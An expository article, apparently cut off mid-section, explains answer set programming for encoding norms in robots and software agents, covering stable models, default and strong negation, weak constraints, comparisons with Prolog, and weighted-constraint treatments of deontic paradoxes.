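# Answer set programming for safety rules in artificial agents

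## Norms, logic programs and answer sets

Answer set programming (ASP) is a form of logic programming. The programmer describes a problem as a set of rules, and software called a solver computes the consistent sets of conclusions that the rules support. Each of these sets, called an answer set, represents one solution. The theory began with *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1988), which defined the meaning of sets of rules that contain the word "not". Gelfond and Lifschitz added another kind of negation in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* (1991). In 1999, separate papers by Lifschitz, by Marek and Truszczyński, and by Niemelä independently presented the approach as a distinct programming paradigm, according to *Answer set programming and agents* (Dyoub, Costantini and De Gasperis, 2018). Engineers have since used it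 to configure railway safety systems and to manage the workforce of a seaport.

Researchers also use ASP to write rules of conduct for artificial agents, meaning robots or software that choose their own actions. These rules are awkward to express in logic because they have exceptions, they conflict, and agents break them.

### Norms

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits something and that an agent is able to violate. Obligation and prohibition are two sides of one notion, since a duty to keep quiet is a ban on making noise. Permission is less tidy. In a weak sense a visitor has permission to open a hospital door whenever no norm forbids it; in a strong sense the visitor has permission only once somebody with the authority to grant it has done so. The two senses come apart where the rulebook is silent, and a designer has to decide which of them a robot should go by. (Nobody can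 violate a permission, of course. Permissions belong among the norms because they limit the obligations and prohibitions around them.)

A robot can violate a norm, such as a "no entry" sign on an open door, but not a physical constraint, such as a wall. A model of the building can leave out action sequences that lead through the wall, since none are possible. It needs to include those that lead past the sign, because the violation is a fact to record and often raises the question of what the robot should do next. A formal language that could not represent the robot on the wrong side of the door would treat the norm as a physical constraint.

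Most everyday norms are defeasible, meaning they normally hold but give way to an exception or a stronger norm. For example, a driver must stop at a red light, but not when a police officer waves the traffic through. A contrary-to-duty obligation arises because the agent has violated another obligation. For example, a borrower must return a library book on time, and must pay a fine if they return it late.

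An exception removes a duty, whereas a contrary-to-duty obligation applies once a duty has been broken. They are easy to confuse because both describe what happens when someone departs from the main rule. The driver whom the officer waves through has done nothing wrong, because the duty to stop had lapsed. The late borrower owes the fine because he broke a duty that still applied. Encoding the fine as an exception ("return the book on time unless you pay") would wrongly permit anyone who pays to return the book late.

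### Rules, facts and two kinds of negation

A logic program is a collection of rules such as this one, for a delivery robot in a hospital:

```
forbidden(W) :- ward(W), quiet_hours.
```

In English: the robot must not enter W if W is a ward and quiet hours are in force. The part before the sign `:-` is the head, which holds the conclusion. The part after it is the body, which holds the conditions, with commas for "and". A capital letter marks a variable, so the rule covers every ward. A rule without a body is a fact, and it holds unconditionally:

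```
ward(a).
```

The expression `ward(a)` means that a is a ward. Expressions like this, which can be true or false, are called atoms. The solver treats `forbidden(a)` like any other atom, and only further rules connect it with what the robot does.

Exceptions come in through default negation, for which programmers write `not`:

```
forbidden(W) :- ward(W), not emergency(W).
```

The robot must not enter a ward unless the program gives grounds to conclude that there is an emergency in it. The expression `not emergency(a)` is true when the solver cannot derive `emergency(a)`, whatever the reason for that may be. Strong negation, which programmers write as a minus sign, demands more:

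```
-emergency(a).
```

`-emergency(a)` means that there is no emergency in ward a, and it is true only if some fact or rule establishes it.

How much hangs on the difference is clear from an example of John McCarthy's, which Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2026), in *Answer Set Programming*, the updated version of a 2009 tutorial, use to introduce strong negation. An agent at a railway crossing is to cross if no train is approaching. In shortened form, the two candidate encodings are:

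```
cross :- not train.
cross :- -train.
```

Under the upper rule, the agent crosses whenever it has no evidence of a train, even if it has failed to notice one. Under the lower rule, it crosses only once it has established that no train is coming. Eiter and colleagues therefore prefer the lower rule. But default negation can also be the cautious choice. In the ward rule above, it appears in the conditions of a prohibition, so missing information keeps the robot out. The designer has to check which way the agent errs when it lacks information.

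With both negations available, an atom can be true, false or unknown. Gelfond and Lifschitz introduced this extension in 1991 so that logic programs could deal directly with incomplete information, which earlier programs could not do. It is easy to implement, because a solver can treat `-emergency(a)` as one more atom and rule out any set that contains both it and `emergency(a)`. It can cause more difficulty in practice, since a program that unavoidably derives both has no answer set. A single unresolved contradiction between two norms therefore prevents the program from reaching any of its other conclusions.

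### Choices, hard constraints and weak constraints

The rules so far draw conclusions. To describe what an agent could do, a program also needs rules that leave something open. A choice rule puts atoms in braces:

```
{enter(W)} :- ward(W).
```

For each ward, an answer set may include the robot's entry or leave it out. The braces cover what is physically open to the robot and have nothing to do with permission. A disjunctive rule is a close relative:

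```
enter(W) | wait(W) :- ward(W).
```

A disjunctive rule can state that at each ward the robot enters or waits. An answer set contains no more atoms than the rules require, so it includes both of these only if another rule requires it. A program consisting only of a disjunction of three atoms therefore has three answer sets, each containing one atom. Replacing the disjunction with a choice over the same atoms gives eight answer sets, one for each subset, including the empty set.

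A hard constraint is a rule with an empty head. It discards every answer set that satisfies its body:

```
:- enter(W), forbidden(W).
```

No answer set may contain an entry into a ward that the robot must not enter. A weak constraint has the same kind of body but puts a price on it:

```
:~ enter(W), forbidden(W). [5@2, W]
```

Each forbidden entry adds a penalty of 5 at priority level 2. *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (Calimeri, Faber and colleagues, 2019) defines how to add and compare these weights in the standard language of the ASP solver competitions. For each answer set, one adds up the weights of the weak constraints whose bodies are true, separately for each level. Of two answer sets, the better one has the smaller sum at the highest level where their sums differ. An answer set is optimal if no other is better, so several can be optimal.

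So weights trade off only within a level. An answer set with a penalty of 1 at level 2 and none at level 1 is worse than one with no penalty at level 2 and a penalty of 1,000 at level 1. If a designer puts "do not injure" on a higher level than "do not be late", no amount of lateness justifies even the slightest injury, which may not be what the designer intended.

The solver counts each distinct entry in the square brackets once, and the `W` keeps the entries for different wards distinct. If the programmer leaves it out, a robot that enters two forbidden wards receives a penalty of 5 instead of 10. The weights have to be whole numbers because the standard language and the mainstream systems support only integers, according to *Extending Answer Set Programming with Rational Numbers* (2023). To make one norm one and a half times as important as another, a programmer can give them weights of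 3 and 2.

### What an answer set is

The meaning of a program without `not` is the smallest set of atoms that satisfies all its rules. To compute it, one starts with the facts and repeatedly adds the head of every rule whose body already holds, until nothing new can be added. This procedure can fail for programs with `not`, because an early conclusion may depend on the absence of an atom that is derived later.

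Gelfond and Lifschitz solved this by guessing the whole set of conclusions of a program P, a candidate set of atoms M, and then testing the guess.

1. Delete every rule whose body contains `not b` for some atom b in M. If M is right, that condition fails.
2. Delete all remaining `not` expressions from the bodies of the other rules. If M is right, those conditions hold.

The remaining rules form the reduct of P relative to M. The reduct contains no default negation, so it has exactly one smallest set of conclusions. M is an answer set, called a stable model in 1988, if and only if it equals that set. An answer set is meant to represent beliefs that a rational agent could hold given the program, because an agent who assumes M and reasons from the rules derives all of M and nothing else.

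Here is a program small enough to work out by hand, with a single ward and therefore no variables:

```
ward.
forbidden :- ward, not emergency.
enter :- ward, not wait.
wait :- ward, not enter.
```

The program contains five atoms, so there are 32 candidate sets. Every answer set contains `ward`, because it is a fact. None contains `emergency`, because no rule has it as its head. The condition `not emergency` therefore always holds, so every answer set contains `forbidden`. Only `enter` and `wait` are still undecided, which leaves four candidates.

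| Candidate M | What the reduct keeps of the last two rules | Conclusions of the reduct | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ward, forbidden, enter | `enter :- ward.` | ward, forbidden, enter | yes |
| ward, forbidden, wait | `wait :- ward.` | ward, forbidden, wait | yes |
| ward, forbidden, enter, wait | neither | ward, forbidden | no |
| ward, forbidden | `enter :- ward.` and `wait :- ward.` | ward, forbidden, enter, wait | no |

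The program has two answer sets. The prohibition holds in both, and in one the robot breaks it. Adding the fact `emergency.` removes the rule for `forbidden` from the reduct, and the answer sets become {ward, emergency, enter} and {ward, emergency, wait}. The new fact has removed an earlier conclusion, which cannot happen in classical logic. Logicians call this nonmonotonic reasoning, and defeasible norms require it.

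The test also excludes conclusions that hold each other up. Suppose that two employees can each authorise the other:

```
authorised(a) :- authorised(b).
authorised(b) :- authorised(a).
```

The situation in which both employees have authorisation satisfies these rules if they are read as plain implications, but it is not an answer set. Every member of an answer set must be derivable without assuming itself. The rules contain no `not`, so the reduct is the program itself, and nothing can be derived from it because it has no facts. The only answer set is therefore the empty one.

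Some programs have no answer set. The standard example is the single rule `p :- not p.` If p is assumed absent, the rule derives it. If p is assumed present, the rule is removed and nothing supports p. Eiter and colleagues show that a hard constraint is shorthand for a rule of this form, with a fresh atom in place of p and the body of the constraint as extra conditions. The contradiction arises only when the body is true, so the constraint rules out exactly the candidates in which it is.

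In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz were looking for the one correct meaning of a program, so they defined their semantics only for programs with exactly one stable model. A program with several counted as a failure, as did a program with none. The change in 1999 was largely one of attitude. If a program describes a problem, each answer set is a solution, and having no answer set means that the problem has no solution.

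When a program has several answer sets, an atom is a cautious consequence if it belongs to all of them and a brave consequence if it belongs to at least one. In the four-rule program, `forbidden` is a cautious consequence, while `enter` is only a brave one. Queries in the standard language use the cautious reading, and Calimeri and colleagues note that every query is true when a program has no answer sets. A designer who asks whether the robot always stays out of the ward will therefore get a yes from a program whose norms contradict each other, so it is wise to check first that the program has an answer set.

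### Guess and check, ground and solve

Most ASP programs follow a pattern that programmers call guess and check. Choice or disjunctive rules span the space of candidate solutions, ordinary rules work out what follows from each candidate, and constraints throw out the unacceptable ones. With two wards, one of them in an emergency, the hospital example becomes:

```
ward(a). ward(b). emergency(b).
{enter(W)} :- ward(W).
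forbidden(W) :- ward(W), not emergency(W).
:- enter(W), forbidden(W).
```

The choice rule generates four candidates: the robot enters neither ward, only a, only b, or both. The prohibition holds only for ward a, so the constraint removes the two candidates in which the robot enters a, leaving two answer sets. The programmer states the problem without specifying how to find these sets, and the solver does the search.

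Suppose now that the robot must deliver medicine to ward a, which the programmer adds as `:- not enter(a).` The program then has no answer set, and the solver reports only that it is unsatisfiable. If the programmer replaces the hard constraint on forbidden entries with the earlier weak constraint, the solver returns two answer sets, one in which the robot enters only ward a and one in which it enters both wards, each with a penalty of 5. The norm is still in force in both, and the robot violates it. A contrary-to-duty obligation such as `must_report :- enter(W), forbidden(W).` has an effect only in this version, because it needs an answer set in which the violation occurs, and the hard constraint eliminates all of those.

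Between the text of the program and its answer sets most systems go through two stages, grounding and solving. The grounder replaces the variables by the relevant constants. The rule for `forbidden` turns into one rule for ward a and one for ward b:

```
forbidden(a) :- ward(a), not emergency(a).
forbidden(b) :- ward(b), not emergency(b).
```

The number of such copies can grow exponentially with the number of variables in a rule, which causes much of the trouble with large programs. The solver then searches the variable-free program for answer sets, using methods derived from those for propositional satisfiability. This search always terminates in principle, unlike query evaluation in the older language Prolog. It can still take a long time, because deciding whether a variable-free program has any answer set is NP-complete even without disjunctive rules, and no known method is fast on every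 input. If the program contains weak constraints, the solver then optimises by looking for answer sets with a lower total penalty until it has shown that none exists.

The two systems that appear most often are clingo, which combines a grounder and a solver, and DLV. Goal-directed systems such as s(CASP) instead start from a query and reason backwards through the relevant rules, without grounding the program first.

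A solver of either kind computes conclusions but is not an agent by itself. Dyoub and colleagues argue that ASP suits an agent's commonsense reasoning and planning, but that an architecture which recomputes answer sets at every step is too rigid for quick reactions and communication. They recommend using ASP as one module among several. Their position paper bases this argument on a survey of existing architectures and reports no measurements. The survey includes an early example of norms expressed in ASP. In 2006, Cliffe and colleagues translated formal descriptions of institutions, with their obligations, permissions and violations, into ASP programs in which each answer set is one possible history of events. A designer could then inspect the institution's rules by looking through the histories, including those in which somebody breaks them.

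## What answer sets add when rules have exceptions or conflict

Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, dates from 1972, and programmers used it for rules with exceptions years before Gelfond and Lifschitz defined stable models. A designer could therefore write a robot's norms in Prolog instead of ASP, and for some tasks Prolog would work just as well.

The core of Prolog consists of Horn clauses, which are rules with a single conclusion and no negated conditions. Horn clauses cannot express exceptions, because a new fact can add conclusions but never remove one. Prolog supplements them with negation as failure, in which the condition `\+ p` succeeds when every attempt to prove `p` fails. Prolog answers a query by reasoning backwards from it, trying the rules from top to bottom and each rule's conditions from left to right.

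### An exception withdraws a conclusion

The prohibition on entering wards looks almost the same in Prolog as in ASP:

```
ward(a). ward(b). emergency(b).
forbidden(W) :- ward(W), \+ emergency(W).
```

Given the query `forbidden(a)`, Prolog looks for a proof of `emergency(a)`, finds none and answers yes. Adding the fact `emergency(a).` changes the answer to no. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. With the rule `emergency(W) :- alarm(W), \+ drill(W).`, an alarm lifts the prohibition unless there is a drill.

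For norms that merely have exceptions, ASP gives the same answers as Prolog. A program of ordinary rules in which no atom depends on its own negation, even indirectly, has exactly one answer set. Prolog's answers match that answer set as long as its search ends and the variables in a negated condition have values when Prolog evaluates it.

### No evidence of danger, or evidence of no danger

In McCarthy's railway crossing example, often told with a school bus, the rule `cross :- -train.` is safer than `cross :- not train.` because it requires proof that no train is coming. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) gives an example of such proof, in which sensors confirm that the tracks are clear within a safety range.

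The safer rule for crossing still forbids nothing. It only withholds a reason to cross, and another rule might supply one. *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics* for Extended Logic Programming compares two prohibitions that could go with it:

```
-cross :- train.
-cross :- not -train.
```

The upper rule applies only when the driver knows of a train. The lower rule applies until someone establishes that there is no train, so it also covers a driver with no information.

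With both negations, a program can also treat ignorance as a situation in its own right. *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates* (2014) takes up a version of the crossing with three actions:

```
cross  :- -train.
wait   :- train.
listen :- not train, not -train.
```

Suppose an approaching train has just gone past. If the program then makes `-train` true, the bus crosses at once, possibly in front of another train. If the program only stops treating `train` as true, the bus listens first, because the passing of one train doesn't establish that no other is coming.

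Prolog has no strong negation, but a programmer can get most of its effect from an extra predicate such as `no_train`. Prolog will accept `train` and `no_train` together, whereas an ASP solver rejects any set containing both `train` and `-train`. This check is equivalent to a single hard constraint, so the advantage is modest. ASP also lets the designer decide, for each predicate, whether to treat missing information as false. If a hospital's duty roster is complete, the rule `-on_duty(N) :- nurse(N), not on_duty(N).` establishes that any nurse not listed is off duty. Few designers would want the same rule for trains, since a missing report of a train doesn't establish that there is no train.

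### Two defaults defeat each other

The gap widens when two norms each hold unless the other does. Suppose a delivery robot should stay silent during quiet hours, unless it has to announce itself, and should announce itself when it carries a heavy load, unless it has to stay silent:

```
quiet_hours. heavy_load.
silent   :- quiet_hours, not announce.
announce :- heavy_load, not silent.
```

Translated into standard Prolog, this program never answers the query `silent`. To prove `silent`, Prolog has to show that `announce` fails, and to show that, it has to evaluate `silent` again.

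The well-founded semantics, which Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf introduced in 1988, avoids the loop by adding a third truth value. It gives every program of this kind exactly one model, in which each atom is true, false or undefined. Here `quiet_hours` and `heavy_load` are true, and `silent` and `announce` are undefined. Some Prolog systems compute this model, including XSB since 1997. For programs without variables, computing it takes at most quadratic time in the length of the program, which is useful for a robot that needs a quick answer. In this case, however, the model doesn't determine whether the robot should stay silent or make the announcement.

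ASP returns two answer sets, one in which the robot stays silent and one in which it announces itself. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) calls this pattern an even loop over negation, because each atom depends on itself through an even number of negations. The paper describes the answer sets as alternative possible worlds. Each is a consistent way of applying the norms.

Having the alternatives laid out makes some further conclusions available. Add two rules under which the robot slows down whichever norm it follows:

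```
slow_down :- silent.
slow_down :- announce.
```

Both answer sets now contain `slow_down`, so it is a cautious consequence. The well-founded semantics leaves it undefined because neither of the conditions that would support it is established. `silent` and `announce` are only brave consequences, since each belongs to just one answer set. A robot that acts only on cautious consequences will slow down but act on neither `silent` nor `announce`. A robot that also acts on brave consequences must choose one answer set and follow all of it, because combining consequences from both would require it to be silent and announce itself at the same time.

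Whether brave or cautious reasoning is safer depends on the conclusion. A careful robot would treat an action as forbidden if any answer set forbids it (brave reasoning), but as permitted only if every answer set permits it (cautious reasoning). Such a robot stands still whenever two norms conflict, and standing still may itself break a norm, for instance when a patient needs help.

### Generating actions and filtering them

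So far the rules have drawn conclusions about a given situation. An agent also has to pick something to do, and for this ASP has choice rules and constraints:

```
quiet_hours.
action(enter). action(wait). action(call_nurse).
1 {do(A) : action(A)} 1.
:- do(enter), quiet_hours, not emergency.
:- do(wait), emergency.
```

The numbers around the braces require each answer set to contain exactly one action. With the facts as given, that action is either waiting or calling a nurse. If somebody adds `emergency.`, it is either entering or calling a nurse.

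For a single action, Prolog can do this nearly as well, with a rule that lists the actions and a negated condition that removes the ones ruled out. ASP has a clearer advantage when choices depend on one another, as when three robots must not block the same corridor and at least one of them has to stay near the lift. A programmer can express this in ASP with two more constraints, but in Prolog has to write the search through the combinations, and the order of the rules and conditions affects how the program behaves.

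Suppose a programmer swaps the two conditions in the short ward program, so that the Prolog rule reads `forbidden(W) :- \+ emergency(W), ward(W).`, and then asks which wards are forbidden. Prolog checks whether there is an emergency anywhere, finds the one in ward b, and answers that no ward is forbidden, although the correct answer is ward a. In ASP, the order of the conditions doesn't affect the meaning. Lecture slides from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) list this as a difference from Prolog, along with ASP's lack of any procedural control.

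An ASP solver's search also always ends, because a finite program without variables has only finitely many candidate sets. Standard Prolog loops forever on the example of two employees who could each authorise the other, whereas an ASP solver returns the empty set. But this guarantee applies only after grounding. A rule such as `step(T+1) :- step(T).` keeps producing new numbers, so the grounder never finishes unless the programmer sets an upper limit. ASP programs restricted to finite grounding therefore cannot express every computation that Prolog can.

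### What Prolog could do with a statute

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) applies the older approach to a large piece of legislation, the 1981 Act that defines British citizenship. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in the summer of 1983 without expert legal help. The group estimated that the complete program would have about 500 rules. By December 1983, a self-contained part of about 150 rules, covering how people acquire citizenship, was running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The system prompted the user for missing facts and explained its conclusions on request. The group tried it on a limited number of real and hypothetical people and found its speed acceptable, but never intended it for actual use.

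Exceptions gave little trouble. Section 11, for instance, states a general rule and then a list of people to whom it does not apply. The group defined a predicate for being on that list and put its negation among the conditions of the general rule:

```
citizen_s11(X) :- meets_11_1(X), \+ prevented_by_11_2(X).
```

An abandoned baby proved harder. The Act presumes that a newborn infant found abandoned in the United Kingdom was born there to a qualifying parent, meaning one who was a British citizen or settled in the country, unless the contrary is shown. So the program has to conclude that the baby has a qualifying parent if it cannot prove that the baby has none. Suppose that both "not"s are negation as failure and nobody knows who the parents are. Prolog cannot prove that a parent qualifies, so it concludes that none does, and denies the baby citizenship. The Act intends the opposite. Sergot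 and colleagues recognised that the inner "not" had to be an ordinary negation, which needs proof of its own. In simplified form, ASP handles the presumption in one line:

```
citizen(X) :- foundling(X), not -qualifying_parent(X).
```

Without strong negation, the group rewrote some negative conditions as positive ones, replacing "not born in the UK" with "born outside the UK". Doing the same for the conditions on the parents would have meant working through too many provisions of the Act, so they had the program ask the user, which they did not find entirely satisfactory. They also noticed that the program has to withdraw the child's citizenship if the parents turn up later and neither qualifies. The Act has no provision for this, so its drafters seem not to have foreseen it.

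Other difficulties would have arisen in any programming language, including ASP, because the hard part was working out what the drafters meant. For example, some clauses concern people who would have become citizens if they had not died, and the group had to write a second set of rules for them.

The experiment is strong evidence that negation as failure can cope with exceptions at the scale of a real statute. It is much weaker evidence about conflicts. Sergot and colleagues expected never to need a conclusion of the form "A or B", since legislation is meant to be definite, and they did not need one for the Act. Most of the Act defines a status, which a person has or lacks. Hardly any of the translated rules impose a duty that somebody could break, and a program meant to give one answer per person does not need several answer sets.

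### Norms whose exceptions are already in place

More recently, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) argue for dispensing with default negation as well, in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*. They start from a method that Townsend and colleagues proposed in 2022 for eliciting such rules, known as SLEEC rules. Philosophers, lawyers and experts on the setting draft a rule in ordinary language, compare it with what the robot can do, resolve the conflicts they find, and repeat. In the standard example, a nursing-home robot should open the curtains when a user tells it to. If the user is undressed, it should instead leave them closed and say why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

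The translation depends on the word "unless". One could take "A unless B" to mean that A holds exactly when B does not. Troquard and colleagues reject this with an example: a speaker can announce that Ana will be at a meeting unless she is in Rome, and then add that she might join by video from there. The addition does not contradict the announcement, so the announcement cannot have meant that she stays away when in Rome. It only suggested it. "A unless B" therefore means "if not B, then A", and "in which case C" adds "if B, then C". Applying this repeatedly to the curtain rule gives three plain implications:

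- If the user asks and is dressed, the robot must open the curtains.
- If the user asks, is not dressed and is not distressed, the robot must keep them closed and explain.
- If the user asks, is not dressed and is distressed, the robot must open the curtains.

These are formulas of classical propositional logic, so any standard solver for that logic can derive the robot's obligations from them. The translation is at most quadratically longer than the original rule, though reasoning with many such rules can still be slow in the worst case, as in propositional logic generally. Troquard and colleagues also wrote the rule in ASP and Prolog and got the expected obligations for a few combinations of facts, but they did not test it on a robot.

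The argument is convincing for rules of this form. Their exceptions come in a fixed order, each with its own instruction, and the experts have already decided what should happen in every case, so a solver for nonmonotonic reasoning is unnecessary.

However, the ASP version changes the meaning in one respect. It expresses "not dressed" by default negation, so a user whose state of dress the robot has not detected counts as undressed. If the user is also known not to be distressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed. In that situation, the classical formulas imply only that one of the two instructions applies, without determining which. Keeping the curtains closed may well be the better default, but it is a decision about missing information that the elicited rule did not contain.

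Troquard and colleagues limit their claim to norms that people have elicited as SLEEC rules, and grant that special formalisms are valuable for complex norms outside that format. At least three kinds of case fall outside the SLEEC format or fit it badly.

One difficulty is that exceptions can arrive after a rule is written. In classical logic, adding a premise never withdraws a conclusion, so adding an exception for fire alarms means recompiling the curtain rule. That is easy if one team maintains all the rules, but awkward if the exception comes from a fire regulation that another body can change. In ASP or Prolog, the curtain rule can include a condition such as `not overridden(curtains)`, and a separate rule for `overridden` can encode the regulation.

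Two separately elicited rules can also conflict. In the compiled formulas, the obligation to open the curtains and the obligation to keep them closed are independent variables, so both can follow without inconsistency. If a designer adds a formula that forbids the combination, the solver will detect the clash. But contradictory premises imply every statement in classical logic, so the robot gets no usable instruction.

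Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another duty is broken, are easy to encode wrongly in the SLEEC format. A designer may attach the late borrower's fine with "unless" and "in which case", but this makes the fine an exception and cancels the duty the borrower broke. The fine needs its own rule, and the original duty must stay in force.

### Exposing conflicts or settling them in advance

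If ASP adds most when rules conflict, it matters how a designer handles the several answer sets that a conflict produces. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright argues that a program for a law-abiding machine should expose legal conflicts so that somebody with authority can resolve them. In one of her examples, a town's laws require drivers to stop at stop signs and forbid them to stop in front of military bases. The two laws conflict when a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base, which can happen even if every legislator was careful.

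Standard deontic logic, the classical logic of obligation, excludes such cases with an axiom that nobody can have two opposed obligations. Without the axiom, two opposed obligations imply that every action is obligatory. Logicians have weakened other principles to prevent this, but Wright objects that the resulting systems keep both obligations, block some of the inferences from them, and never require anyone to decide between them. Her own standard comes from Kant's philosophy of law. Real laws do contradict each other, but the obligations that a state enforces must be consistent, so an authority has to qualify one of the rules.

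Her main example, which she takes from the legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón, is a minor who has killed someone, under one law that requires the punishment of killers and another that forbids the punishment of minors. A natural first attempt fails:

```
killer. minor.
punish  :- killer, not minor.
-punish :- minor, not killer.
```

Each rule gives way because the condition of the other is true. The only answer set contains the two facts, and the conflict has vanished without a verdict. Wright therefore makes each rule give way to the opposite conclusion:

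```
punish  :- killer, not -punish.
-punish :- minor, not punish.
```

This program has two answer sets, one for each possible judgment. In a fuller version, Wright adds atoms that record which rule has been qualified. That produces a third answer set, in which both rules are qualified and the court decides nothing. She excludes it with a constraint that requires a ruling.

Cautious reasoning would establish only the known fact that there is a killer who is a minor, and would leave the punishment open. On her Kantian view, enforcement without a determinate ruling and failure to enforce are both wrongful coercion. She therefore requires the court to select exactly one answer set, which she calls credulous reasoning. This is stricter than drawing brave consequences, because the court has to accept everything in the answer set it selects.

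In a second example, a shooting meets the definitions of both murder and self-defence, and the program returns one answer set that forbids it and one that permits it. Criminal law settled this conflict long ago, so Wright writes that decision into the program by making self-defence an explicit exception to the murder rule. The program then has a single answer set, in which the shooting is permissible. The murder rule keeps its general condition for further exceptions, so a later case about necessity or insanity can qualify it again.

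Many conflicts do not need to be exposed, because the lawmaker has already said which rule prevails. Kowalski, in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989), discusses the power of the Secretary of State to deprive people of British citizenship. The Nationality Act grants this power on certain grounds, "subject to the provisions of this section", and a later subsection forbids its use unless the minister is satisfied that the person's remaining a citizen is not conducive to the public good. Written as two independent rules, these provisions could imply both that the minister may act and that he may not. Kowalski treats the prohibition as a constraint instead:

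```
may_deprive :- grounds.
:- may_deprive, not public_good_test.
```

In ASP this is not yet enough. If there are grounds but the minister has not met the test, the program has no answer set at all. The missing information is in the words "subject to", which indicate that the power should yield. Kowalski builds it in by moving the test into the rule:

```
may_deprive :- grounds, public_good_test.
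```

The conflict can no longer arise, and Prolog can run the result. But the program now resembles the text of the Act less closely, which makes it harder to check and amend.

Explicit priorities between rules, or weights on weak constraints, extend the same idea to norms that lack such wording. They suit an agent that has to act within seconds and cannot wait for a court, but they hide the conflicts that worry Wright. If two norms carry the weights 3 and 2, the solver will follow the heavier one whenever they clash, even in situations the designer never considered, and the output will not show which situations those are. Wright's program instead lists the possible judgments without giving a reason to prefer one of them. If an agent simply takes the first answer set its solver finds, its choice depends on the search procedure.

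The two positions overlap, since Wright accepts a priority rule as one way for a court to resolve a conflict. She rejects a resolution that nobody with authority has made. A designer could respect this by running the norms without priorities before the robot goes into service, collecting the situations that produce more than one answer set, and having the responsible people settle those. It is unknown how well this would work with hundreds of norms. Each of Wright's examples contains two conflicting rules, and every additional rule that can give way doubles the number of combinations of qualified rules.

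## Norms as weighted soft constraints

A designer who wants to settle conflicts between norms in advance can give each norm a weak constraint, or soft constraint, and let the solver minimise the penalties. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, turned this idea into a general method, with a fixed block of rules that goes into every program and a template for each kind of obligation. The paper condenses Hatschka's master's thesis, *Representing Normative Reasoning in Answer Set Programming Using Weak Constraints* (2022), which gives longer programs and their answer sets.

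The templates come from deontic paradoxes, short puzzles in which standard deontic logic leads to unacceptable conclusions. The thesis encodes twelve of them, including Chisholm's paradox about contrary-to-duty obligations. For each one, Hatschka checked whether the optimal answer sets contained the obligations that he judged common sense would suggest.

### The common core

The fixed block, called the common core, mentions no particular norm. In the notation of the standard language and with longer names for the predicates, it looks like this:

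```
obl(X)  | -obl(X)  :- act(X).
forb(X) | -forb(X) :- act(X).
do(X)   | -do(X)   :- act(X).
:- obl(X), forb(X).
:- forb(X), do(X).
-possible(X) :- -do(X), act(X).
:- obl(X), -possible(X).
:- do(X), -possible(X).
happens(X) :- do(X).
:~ obl(X).  [1@1, X]
:~ forb(X). [1@1, X]
```

For every action X, the first three rules generate the eight combinations of whether X is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. The hard constraints then discard every combination in which X is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent does X when it is forbidden. Under the rules about `possible`, X counts as not possible if the agent does not do it, and nothing impossible can be obligatory, so the agent does everything that is obligatory.

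Four combinations survive:

- The action is obligatory and the agent does it.
- The action is forbidden and the agent does not do it.
- The action is neither, and the agent does it.
- The action is neither, and the agent does not do it.

The two weak constraints at the end remove obligations and prohibitions that the program has merely guessed. Each obligation or prohibition adds a penalty of 1 at level 1, the lowest level, so it appears in an optimal answer set only if a higher-level norm requires it. Where no norm applies, the agent may act or not. This is weak permission, and the core has no predicate for strong permission.

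### Six kinds of obligation

A norm enters the program as a weak constraint at level 2 or above. Here is a duty to mail a letter, with burning the letter as a second available action:

```
act(mail). act(burn).
:~ -obl(mail). [1@2, mail]
```

The weak constraint penalises answer sets in which mailing the letter is not obligatory. Including the obligation costs 1 at level 1 and leaving it out costs 1 at level 2, so the solver includes it whenever it can. The core then ensures that the agent mails the letter. (The label `mail` keeps this penalty separate from those of other norms. DLV, the system that Hatschka and colleagues used, needs no such labels.)

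They also use this short program to address Ross's paradox. In standard deontic logic, if one action logically implies another, an obligation to do the first implies an obligation to do the second. Mailing the letter implies mailing it or burning it, so an obligation to mail the letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it. Someone who fails to mail the letter can then fulfil this second obligation by burning it.

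The ASP program has two optimal answer sets. Both contain `obl(mail)` and neither contains `obl(burn)`. They differ in whether the agent also burns the letter, which no norm forbids. To exclude mailing and burning the same letter, the writer has to add `:- do(mail), do(burn).`

When mailing is impossible, the program derives no obligation. If the writer had included a separate duty to mail or burn the letter, burning it would then be obligatory.

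The method has templates for six kinds of obligation. Each weak constraint also needs a weight and a level. Prohibitions use `-forb` instead of `-obl`.

| Kind | Template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | `:~ -obl(a).` | Mail the letter. |
| Conditional | `:~ condition, -obl(a).` | At a formal event, wear a suit. |
| Disjunctive | `:~ -obl(a), -obl(b).` | Bring dessert or salad. |
| Conjunctive | `:~ not both.` with `both :- obl(a), obl(b).` | Buy lettuce and dressing for the salad you promised. |
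| With an exception | `:~ -obl(a), not exception.` | Do not park here, except at night. |
| Contrary-to-duty | `:~ -do(a), -obl(b).` | If you miss the meeting, tell your boss. |

A disjunctive obligation produces one optimal answer set for each way of fulfilling it. If a guest must bring dessert or salad, bringing dessert is obligatory in one set and bringing salad in the other, although the guest need not bring either one in particular. The brave consequences, which hold in at least one optimal answer set, therefore include two obligations instead of one.

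The conjunctive template is for duties where partial fulfilment has no value. For example, a guest who brings only the dressing has not partly kept the promise. If partial fulfilment does have value, two regular obligations are enough. The helper atom `both` keeps the program short. Without it, a conjunction of n actions would need 2ⁿ − 1 weak constraints, one for each combination of one or more omitted actions.

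Encoding an exception requires deciding what the rule means. In one of the puzzles, diners must not eat with their fingers but are told to eat cold asparagus that way. Hatschka encodes two readings. In one, the asparagus creates a stronger duty, at level 3, to use the fingers. In the other, it only lifts the ban, so the diner may use either fingers or a fork.

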